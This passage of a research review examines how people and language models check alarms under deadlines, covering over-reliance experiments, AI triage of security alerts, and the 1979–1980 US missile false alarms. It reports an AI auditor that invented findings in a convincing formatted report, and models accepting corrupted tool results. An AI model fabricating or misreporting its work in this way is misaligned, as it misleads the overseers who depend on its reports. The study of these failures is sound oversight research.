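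The officers read about the invasion of a fictional island and judged written assessments of the situation, such as a claim that most islanders would support an American landing. They then received new information and judged each assessment again. Each test took about 40 minutes, so this experiment did not test rapid decisions either.

The researchers measured accuracy by how close an officer's rating came to that of a retired lieutenant general. Trained officers were significantly more accurate on two of the eight problems. On the problem about the islanders' support, they scored 4.3 out of 5, against 3.6 for untrained officers. The general had predicted that training would help most on that problem, which makes the result more convincing. But the published averages imply that only four untrained officers answered each of these two problems in the final test. If training had no effect and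 the eight comparisons were independent, at least two significant differences would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The general and a second expert also agreed only moderately, so it is unclear how good a standard his ratings were.

### Puzzles against the clock

Larger and newer experiments have used real-time deadlines, though mostly with members of the public. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation. Its choice was the best one 60% of the time, workable but inferior 20% of the time, and wrong 20% of the time.

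Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of all three. In the main experiment, half of the 316 participants had a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that.

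| AI advice | Accuracy without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle without and with timer | Over-reliance without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 and 0.51 | 86 and 44 | not applicable |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 and 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 and 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 0.36 and 0.44 |

Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that participants matched. When participants saw the advice from the start, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Some of the matched recommendations were workable medicines, and participants might have chosen some of them without help, so these figures overstate how often the AI led people into a serious mistake.

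The AI's advice still greatly helped people under time pressure, whose accuracy without it was only 0.51. But the AI alone would have scored 0.70, and people who saw its advice immediately improved on that by just 0.04. An organisation that employs an overseer to catch a machine's mistakes would get little for its money from so small an improvement.

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. Only the half that over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without it. This comparison is partly circular, because following bad advice lowers a person's score by definition. But the researchers also sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and found much the same pattern in the last ten. Over-reliance seems to be a fairly stable habit, at least over a short session, although short personality questionnaires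 hardly predicted it.

Among people under the timer who got the mixture of arrangements, the half who relied more on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant half were no more accurate when they answered first. An organisation could therefore use cases with known answers to identify overseers who rely too much on the AI, and require only those overseers to answer before seeing its advice. The researchers found the difference between the two halves by exploring their data and have not tested such a system.

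Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle did not rise significantly under the timer. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after the timer was gone.

### High stakes and short deadlines

A serious alarm combines high stakes with a short deadline. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested these pressures separately. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do barely better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of an AI that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. They normally earned 50 cents for each correct final answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each mistake, and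 in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. With a 30-second deadline, people rushed more than they needed to, and their accuracy fell slightly. They took about 20 seconds per review, although they had needed only about 30 without a deadline.

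The deadline made participants who saw a written explanation with each AI verdict worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They became worse both at using correct advice to fix their mistakes and at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made people rely more on the AI, and some participants said they did. But relying more on the AI cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have led people to accept more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice.

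The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations and asked it to justify every AI verdict, right or wrong. Surprisingly, without extra pressure, people who saw these explanations made better use of both good and bad advice. The deadline cancelled that benefit, perhaps because people no longer had time to notice when a justification was weak. No condition combined the deadline with the threat of a loss, so the experiment can't show which pressure would have the stronger effect in a real emergency.

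### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals might resist bad advice better than volunteers do. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

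The AI reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a DNA test. By this measure, participants followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times in 560 (about 7%), and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. So advice that improved the average estimate could still make decisions based on the 25% minimum worse.

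Participants followed the AI into such an error 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown increased the weight they gave to its estimates from 0.48 to 0.54, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. When they followed the AI into an error, they ended up further from the truth with the countdown, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is uncertain. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

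Experiments have found mixed effects of deadlines on how much people rely on machines. Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings this way because some experiments found less reliance when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually took less notice of the AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI tools, instead calls the evidence for increased reliance "robust" and lists an earlier report by Rosbach's group as part of it. A deadline probably increases reliance when the advice is already on the screen, but may reduce it when people have to change their minds to follow the advice.

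### Wrong advice without a deadline

People also accept wrong advice when nobody is rushing them. In a 2020 experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Hardly anyone chose person C unprompted, but when participants learned that an AI had chosen C, 35% agreed. They said they trusted AI, and several wrote that it does not make mistakes.

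By 2026 most people had seen AI make mistakes, but trust in it was still linked to worse judgment. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half made by AI. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right exactly half the time, so it was worthless. Among those who believed the guidance came from AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who believed it came from people, trust in humans showed no such link. This is a correlation, so something else about the people who favored AI might explain it.

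In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether telling people that an AI makes mistakes protects them from its errors. They ran three experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples. In the first, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, people who had the AI made more mistakes than people who worked without it, even with the warning. The task was easy to do alone, so the AI's correct advice did little to offset its errors.

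The AI's mistakes were always false positives for some participants and always false negatives for others. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference in how readily people followed the two kinds of mistake. A person checking a detector may therefore be about as likely to believe it when it misses a real event as when it raises a false alarm.

Their earlier research also found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after it was gone. Warnings reduced this effect in the new experiments. A human check is most useful when the human's errors are independent of the machine's, so an overseer who has picked up a detector's blind spots by working with it adds little as a second check.

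Making the AI give its reasons is a less dependable remedy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's bare prediction with three kinds of explanation written by a language model. The kind of explanation changed how often people followed the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and this was especially clear when they saw no explanation. The most persuasive kind also made people much slower, which is a drawback for an overseer with minutes to decide. The hotel-review experiment did find a benefit from written reasons, so the effect evidently depends on the task and the text.

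Another approach is to keep the two judgments separate and combine them arithmetically, which worked well for the analysts in the four-tribes trial. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes earlier research on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Combining people's scores with algorithms' scores gave better results than either alone, and in one test, combining a single trained examiner's scores with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. An overseer could likewise record a probability before seeing the machine's. This takes seconds, but it works only if the overseer has some evidence that the machine has not already filtered.

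### How a hurried check goes wrong

A check can fail under pressure because the overseer skips steps. The alien puzzles are good indirect evidence of this. Each puzzle required people to work through several rules, and under the timer, people without AI took about half as long and got many more puzzles wrong. The researchers recorded answers and times but not which rules people read, so it is an inference, though a safe one, that they skipped steps.

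Overseers can also keep their first explanation simply because it came first. Rosbach and colleagues measured a similar effect in numerical estimates. Without the countdown, participants' final estimates depended more on their own earlier judgment (a weight of 0.57) than on the AI's number (0.41). With the countdown, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. No experiment described here tested whether an overseer who first thinks "sensor fault" is less likely to reconsider when time is short.

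Sometimes a second source can't confirm or rule out an alarm in time, as with Petrov's radars. The evidence for this comes from how the equipment works, not from experiments. Participants in the alien-doctor experiment had everything they needed on the screen, and nobody in the other deadline experiments could telephone a colleague or wait for another sensor. The experiments therefore leave out checking a second source, which is one of the most useful things an overseer can do and one of the first that a deadline rules out.

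Finally, people can accept the machine's verdict instead of looking for signs themselves. Many studies have found that people adopt wrong answers they would probably not have reached alone, but there is much less evidence about how this happens. A person who follows bad advice may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked and then trusted the machine's answer over their own. One of Haduong and Smith's participants described following the advice without looking at the evidence under the deadline, and hunting for typing errors the rest of the time. The distinction affects the remedy, because asking people for an answer before showing them the advice makes them look at the evidence but does not stop them from giving way afterwards.

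In all the experiments with AI advice that report an error rate, the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, so participants had many chances to notice its mistakes. An overseer of a better system would see mistakes much less often and might stop looking for them. With a detector of rare events, by contrast, nearly all the alarms could be false, and the overseer might learn to dismiss them without checking, including a real one.

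## Experiments with language models doing the checking

Language models can read a case file in seconds, so they might help with alarms that people have to judge quickly. Researchers have recently tested models on using the analysts' techniques, finding the causes of faults, and reviewing alarms from other systems. The models did well when someone else had listed the possible explanations and worked out what each one predicts, but much worse when they had to do this themselves.

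### Murder mysteries and exam questions

In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) gave 10 models murder mysteries and asked them to pick the culprit from the suspects. Their method, PRISM, draws on criminal investigation and intelligence analysis. One stage filters the information in the story, and another organises hypotheses about who did it. PRISM beat general-purpose prompting strategies on all 10 models, large and small.

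Lee and colleagues then removed parts of PRISM to see which ones mattered. Organising the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement beyond what filtering achieved. The researchers conclude that telling a model what to analyse helps more than having it reason along more paths.

The mysteries suit this approach unusually well. They come from *MuSR* (2023), a reasoning test in which the murderer is always the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The stories also include suspicious facts, such as gang membership, that have no bearing on the answer. A model that sets out the evidence suspect by suspect is already close to reconstructing the rule, but nobody has such a rule for telling real alarms from false ones.

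*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used ACH to settle disagreements between models. A model answered each multiple-choice question several times, then one of three judge models read the answers and gave a final one. The plain judge was only asked for a verdict. The second was prompted to follow the steps of ACH and also check its ratings for bias. The third was a small model trained with rewards for right answers and for following the ACH format, which was then gradually relaxed. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over five models.

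| Exam | One model alone | Plain judge | Judge with ACH prompt | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 69.2 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 47.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.6 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 88.4 |
| All three | 65.9 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 77.5 |

The ACH prompt added about two points overall and nothing on the hardest exam. Some models gained more, such as GLM-4-9B, which went from 70.6% to 74.2% on MMLU, and to 79.6% with the trained judge. But GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, did worse with the ACH prompt than with the plain one on two of the three exams, falling from 71.2% to 64.2% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the average gain came from recovering accuracy that the plain judge had lost. Mistral-7B scored 59.4% on MMLU without a judge, 50.9% with a plain judge and 61.2% with the ACH prompt.

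The trained judge's lead is much larger, but it is hard to say how much is due to ACH. Training a model on exam questions with a reward for right answers would probably help whatever format it used. A model of the same size that its makers had already trained to reason averaged 74.5% with the ACH prompt, only three points behind the trained judge. When Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on the strict ACH format alone, it scored 68.1% on MMLU, worse than the 72.6% from a plain prompt. The benefit appeared only after the second stage of training, which let the model depart from the format.

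All these tasks give the model a list of answers that includes the right one. None of the evidence is forged, and Zhao and colleagues say their method assumes cooperative agents. Every mystery has a murderer, so the model never has to consider that nothing happened, although that is the usual explanation for an alarm.

### Thinking of explanations without a list

The trials with human analysts hardly tested the first step of ACH, thinking of the possible explanations. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 15 models. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 documents, including accident reports, accounts of computer outages and scientific papers. The models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating from the facts that remained. In one condition they answered directly, and in the other they could choose from 12 structured techniques, including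 ACH.

A separate model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into chess-style ratings. The resulting ranking of models closely matched one from human experts. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5 by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. Nine of the 15 models gained, but the median change was only about six points.

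The results behind the average differed by field. For accidents, outages and company finances, models could submit any number of hypotheses, and between 10 and 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques. In the three scientific fields, models had to submit a single hypothesis, and only between two and five did better. The techniques seem to help models produce a broad list more than they help them choose from it. There was some hint of the same pattern among human analysts in RAND's review of finished intelligence.

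A model that uses these techniques might therefore help an overseer work out what else could have set off an alarm. But the ratings measure how broad, distinct and well argued the lists are, not whether they include the true cause. Zhong and colleagues also found that some models thought of several good hypotheses in their working but left them out of the final answer, so an overseer should probably read the working as well.

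### Working out what each explanation predicts

An overseer also has to find evidence that distinguishes between the possible explanations. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built a test that let them follow this search step by step. They simulated organisms with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three visible traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. A model could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and see how the traits changed. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

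All seven models were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. On the medium-difficulty cases, Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55%. A cure doesn't require a correct diagnosis, because changing some other gene can compensate for the fault. An automated overseer could likewise stop an alarm without finding its cause.

Missing evidence explains few of the wrong diagnoses. The researchers could simulate every possible experiment, and in 53 of the 60 organisms the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. But the models were only slightly better than chance at choosing diagnostic experiments. In the 43 organisms where a rival cause fitted the first symptoms but an experiment could rule it out, 24.1% of the experiments the models chose could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random.

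In 91% of sessions, the model still ran at least one experiment that could separate the causes, typically with 16 more experiments to come. Diagnosis accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30. In one session, a model hypothesized that a gene called G008 was the fault and tested this in three ways. All three results contradicted the hypothesis, but 14 experiments later the model gave G008 as its diagnosis.

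The researchers gave all seven models the same 43 records of past experiments, with varying amounts of help, to find out where the reasoning failed.

| What the model received with the record | Accuracy, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| The two rival causes, and the result each one predicts for every experiment | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| The two rival causes only | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.37 to 0.77 |

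When given the predictions, models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion, but every model did worse without the predictions. So the models could compare evidence with the expected signs, as a plausibility check requires, but often could not work out what signs to expect.

The models were also poor at recognising evidence that favours neither cause. When both causes predicted nearly the same result, so that the likelihood ratio was close to 1, the models identified such evidence only 30 to 53% of the time. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer.

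This suggests that people who know a system could list in advance what each kind of real event and false alarm should look like, and a model could compare each new alarm with the list. Nobody has tested this arrangement on alarms, and like any indicator list, it could miss a new kind of attack.

Software could supply some of the predictions instead. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), ten language models chose experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a simulated chemical reaction. After each round, they saw how well every mechanism fitted the data so far. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat a fixed spread of experiments and a standard optimisation method. Weaker models often recognised the plausible mechanisms and described how they differed, but were less reliable at predicting what each would produce in a new experiment. A program that simulated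 every mechanism before choosing the next experiment did better than all ten models.

*AbductionBench* (2026), a collection of tests of reasoning from evidence to explanation, found that models rarely revised their initial hypothesis as new evidence arrived. ACH is meant to correct the same habit in people.

Some of these weaknesses may shrink as models improve. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) adapted a detective board game in which the evidence arrives a little at a time. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. But a detective game, like the murder mysteries, has a solution that its designers meant players to find.

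### When the alarm comes from another machine

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an automated overseer reading a machine's alarm. The experiment used a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Its 150 runs covered normal operation and five faults, with 25 runs of each. For each run, seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, read a summary of the plant's 52 variables and named the plant's condition. They then judged the same run again with one added sentence giving a conventional diagnostic tool's verdict.

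The tool was right more often than the models. In 295 of the 1,050 judgments, the tool was right and the model on its own was wrong, and in 99 the reverse was true. A good overseer would accept the tool's verdict in the first group and reject it in the second.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tool's corrections missed (of 295) | Tool's errors accepted (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.7% | – | – |
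| Tool alone | 83.3% | – | – |
| Model sees the tool's verdict | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| Model also gets an instruction not to defer | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| Model also sees its own first answer | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |
| Perfect choice between model and tool | 92.8% | 0 | 0 |

Seeing the tool's verdict made the models much more accurate, but they still did worse than the tool alone. Their main mistake was ignoring the tool when it was right. They kept a wrong answer in nearly half the cases where the tool could have corrected them, but gave up a right answer in only 15% of the cases where the tool was wrong.

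The instruction told models to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better and not to defer automatically to either source. It made them rely less on the tool. They accepted fewer of its errors but also fewer of its corrections, and overall accuracy did not improve. Reminding them of their own first answer had a stronger effect in the same direction. An operator who adds a line such as "do not simply trust the detector" may therefore make an automated overseer less likely to change its answer without making it more accurate.

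The averages hide large differences between models, and no model was good at both accepting the tool's corrections and keeping right answers that the tool contradicted. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections but kept only 3 of the 12 right answers that the tool contradicted. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers but accepted none of the 15 corrections. It was already as accurate as the tool and gained nothing from seeing the tool's verdict.

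People in the experiments with AI advice mostly had the opposite problem of following bad advice. Kim's wording may explain part of the difference, since Kim presented the tool's verdict as a prior belief and stated in the prompt that it was not physical evidence. Kim also describes research in which models often accepted corrupted results from search engines and other tools, sometimes after noticing something was wrong. How much a model defers to a source seems to depend on the model, the wording and the kind of source, so an organisation would have to test its own combination.

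A test would also have to use a realistic mix of cases. Five-sixths of Kim's runs contained a fault, which made trusting the tool look better than it would in most plants. The tool wrongly reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. At that rate, it would be wrong more than half the time in a plant that nearly always works normally, and an overseer would be right to resist it. Of the 15 errors that models accepted, 14 were false alarms of this kind.

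Bad advice misled models less often when their prompts described the signs to expect. In another of Kim's experiments, models diagnosed faulty bearings from vibration data. Some prompts gave only general statistics, while others added the frequencies at which each kind of fault should show up. On cases that models could solve with either kind of prompt, adding the frequencies made wrong advice less likely to change a right answer, by about 25 percentage points on average. In the chemical plant experiment, regrouping the same measurements did not help.

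### Sorting security alerts

Companies already use language models to sort computer security alerts, most of which are harmless. Tests have measured how often the models dismiss real attacks and how often they flag harmless alerts, and the rates vary widely.

| Who judged | Alerts | Real attacks missed | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100, half of them real | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100, half of them real | 0% | 8% |
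| GPT-5 | 35, five of them real | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35, five of them real | 1 of 5 | 3 of 30 |
| Best of several existing approaches with AI agents | 1,247 from a four-day attack | 40.4% | not given |
| A purpose-built system, AIDA | the same 1,247 | 3.1% | about 1% |
| Human analysts | their ordinary work | 10 to 15% | 20 to 30% |

The first four rows come from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the next two from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and the last from *SIR-Bench* (2026), which took its human figures from security teams' records. The people and the models judged different alerts, so the table cannot show which are better.

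The large gap between the models in the top rows and the agents that missed at least 40% of the attack probably has to do with the task. In the four-day attack, the agents had to search the company's records for evidence and decide when they had seen enough. They were more likely to dismiss a real attack when a search found nothing. But an empty search can be as uninformative as Petrov's empty radar screen, because an agent that looks in the wrong log will find nothing even during a real attack.

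The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before passing it to a person. Passing on a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but if an agent dismisses a real attack, nobody may ever check it again. An overseer should therefore require more evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on, especially when nobody will review the dismissal.

AIDA addresses these faults by structuring how it searches for evidence and reviews each decision. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts while passing 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, the best result for a structured check in any of these experiments. But its designers tested it on the same alerts they had used to study the other agents' failures, and those alerts all came from one attack, so it may do less well against a different attack.

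Attacks were also common in this test. If passing an alert to an analyst counts as judging it real, AIDA's published scores imply that about 18% of the alerts belonged to the attack and that AIDA wrongly passed on about 1% of the harmless ones. If one alert in 1,000 were real and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 13 of the alerts passed on would be real. AIDA would still help analysts a great deal, since they would see just over 1% of the alerts and miss very few attacks.

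### Forged and invented evidence

Models do worse when the evidence is made up. *MedFabric* (2026) tested whether models and other automatic detectors could spot fabricated wording in medical text. Without reliable reference material, neither the detectors nor expert clinicians scored above 60 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed fabrications and false alarms. Detectors were 68 to 91% accurate when they had good evidence to compare the text with, and 57 to 60% accurate when the researchers removed it. Neither the subtlety of the change nor its overlap with the evidence predicted whether a detector would catch it.

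The quality of the reference material therefore matters more than how carefully the checker reads. Skilled forgery makes careful reading even less reliable. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which studies how deceptive evidence affects models, used GPT-5 as a verifier to show that its forged evidence was hard to disprove. A checker has to trace evidence like this to its source.

A model can also produce fabrications while looking for them. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model audited documents into which researchers had planted absurd passages. When it had to check a large batch at once, it invented its findings, writing them in the style of the real planted passages. It presented them in a fluent, correctly formatted report with page numbers, quotations and reasons.

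The paper warns that a reader cannot tell the invented reports from the genuine ones. This is true of a reader who has only the report, but anyone with the documents could search them for the quoted passages, and those quoted in the invented reports did not appear there. An ordinary text search can run this very strict hoop test in a moment, without another language model. It would catch invented findings, but not planted passages that the model had missed.

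### What extra computing time can buy

In *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin describe a design for forecasting events from news. A model fills in a matrix by rating how strongly each article shows each warning sign, and how strongly each sign supports each outcome. They have not yet published accuracy results, but they estimate that the basic version needs about 30 calls to a small model and costs about one cent per question. Many of those calls could run at the same time, so a model could fill in the matrix within ten minutes, which Petrov could not have done.

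An automated overseer does not solve the other problems with deadlines. It can query more sensors and records at once than a person can, but it still has to wait for evidence that does not exist yet. More computing power would not have made an American missile rise above the Soviet radar horizon any sooner.

Giving models more time to think brought limited improvement. When Kim raised the reasoning effort setting for four of the models, their accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points without the tool's verdict but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller rise could be chance. In the bearing experiment, more reasoning did not reliably protect any model from wrong advice.

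Gathering more evidence did not clearly help either. Gogleva and colleagues compared each model's longer sessions with its shorter ones and found a diagnosis rate of 0.26 in the longer sessions and 0.29 in the shorter. Models may have run more experiments on the harder cases, so this does not prove that extra experiments are useless. But in *AbductionBench*, models' questions also became less relevant as an investigation went on, and a relevant first question was associated with a correct final answer. A model with only a few minutes may do better to decide which sign would distinguish a real event from a false alarm than to run every search it can.

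### Whether a second model is a second opinion

One use of spare computing power is to have a second model check the first one's conclusion. As with two sensors combined using Bayes' rule, this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

A model that reviews its own work is a poor second source. In the four-day attack, agents that reviewed their decisions with all their earlier reasoning still in context introduced more errors than they corrected. Several copies of one model are not much better. When Zhao and colleagues had copies of the same model vote on each exam question, the average score was 65.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single copy. The copies tended to make the same mistakes, so voting rarely corrected them.

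Mixing different models helped more. The same small judge, using the same ACH prompt, averaged 48.5% on MMLU-Pro when all the answers came from one model and 55.9% when it saw three answers drawn from a pool of five models. Different models can still share weaknesses. *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) added details about gender, race and personal relationships to neutral murder mysteries. The details were irrelevant to the crime but biased the reasoning of every model tested. If two models share a bias like this, their agreement on a suspect is weaker evidence than it looks.

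A checker that uses different evidence or a different method is more likely to make different mistakes from the system it checks. In Kim's study, the diagnostic tool was a statistical model fitted to past runs of the plant, while the language models reasoned from a written summary. On their own, the language models were right 66% of the time when the tool was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, so their errors were close to independent of the tool's. As a result, a perfect choice between the two would have been right 92.8% of the time.

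The models lost most of this advantage when they had to combine the two judgments themselves. Kim did not test the obvious alternative of recording the model's answer before it sees the tool's verdict, then using a fixed rule, fitted to past cases, to decide between them. Such a rule could account for the tool's tendency to report faults in a plant that is working normally, and could refer disagreements to a person.

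## Case reports of alarms, true and false

In most of the experiments, the task ended when a person or a model gave an answer. During a real alarm, other people may already be acting on the first warning, and a correct answer is no use until it reaches them. The American missile-warning errors of 1979 and 1980 are good examples. They are unusually well documented because officials had to explain them to the president and Congress.

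### American missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Four command posts watched for a Soviet attack. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to the other three: the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that these three posts also received some readings directly from the sensors. Their officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with part of the evidence behind it.

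On 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Simulated data from a test had got into NORAD's live computers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had all the marks of an attempt to destroy America's command centres, bombers and missiles. The test's writers presumably based it on their own idea of a Soviet attack, so an officer who asked only whether the picture looked right would have believed it.

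*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent to President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not have happened in a real mass attack. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally, and the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Petrov's radars could not yet have detected a missile when he had to decide, but these satellites would have detected a launch almost at once. Because they had detected none, the hypothesis of a real attack failed a hoop test.

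Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, but the president was not on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had the records, though he also wanted to reassure the president.

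After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it, though people often blame a technician for loading the wrong tape.

The errors of June 1980 had a simpler cause, a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message with the number of attacking missiles, which was normally zero. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and stayed clear.

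At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, the Pentagon's screen was clear until 12 minutes after the first warning. It then showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

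Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three observations had convinced them the data were wrong:

- None of the sensors had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts' screens disagreed with one another.

Only the second observation depends on a theory of what an attack looks like. The first and third compare one source with another, so they would still be useful if the Soviet Union had planned a kind of attack nobody expected.

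### Why the alert outlasted the doubt

In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a second June memo to Carter, Brown wrote that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. The alert nevertheless lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from official records. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28 and again assessed the information as false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people. This set off further precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off even though every post already thought the alarm was false.

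Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer had called the conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this explanation is far too generous. He suggests that a checklist option for distrusting the display might have helped, since the officers did not feel free to invent one.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The screens at three posts showed different numbers of missiles (2,000, 6 and 2,020). The officers ended their conference within four minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes.

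SAC's bombers on the ground could survive an attack only if they took off in time, so Brown considered it unavoidable that SAC would raise their alert on any warning, however unlikely. Starting engines takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so even a small chance of a real attack justifies it. But SAC's officers could have compared NORAD's figures with the direct sensor readings in seconds. After June, their instructions required them to do so under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

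### Seven conferences a day

These alarms were a tiny fraction of the total. Whenever a sensor detected a possible missile, duty officers at the four posts held a short telephone conference.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |

These are Hart and Goldwater's counts. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, apparently errs in listing a third threat assessment conference for 1980, on 6 June. Altogether, the officers held about seven conferences a day. No alarm ever reached the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

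The two less famous cases show why comparing sensors does not always establish whether an alarm is real. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a falling piece of rocket as a submarine-launched missile, so this time the error was in the sensor itself. William Odom, a White House military aide, got the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

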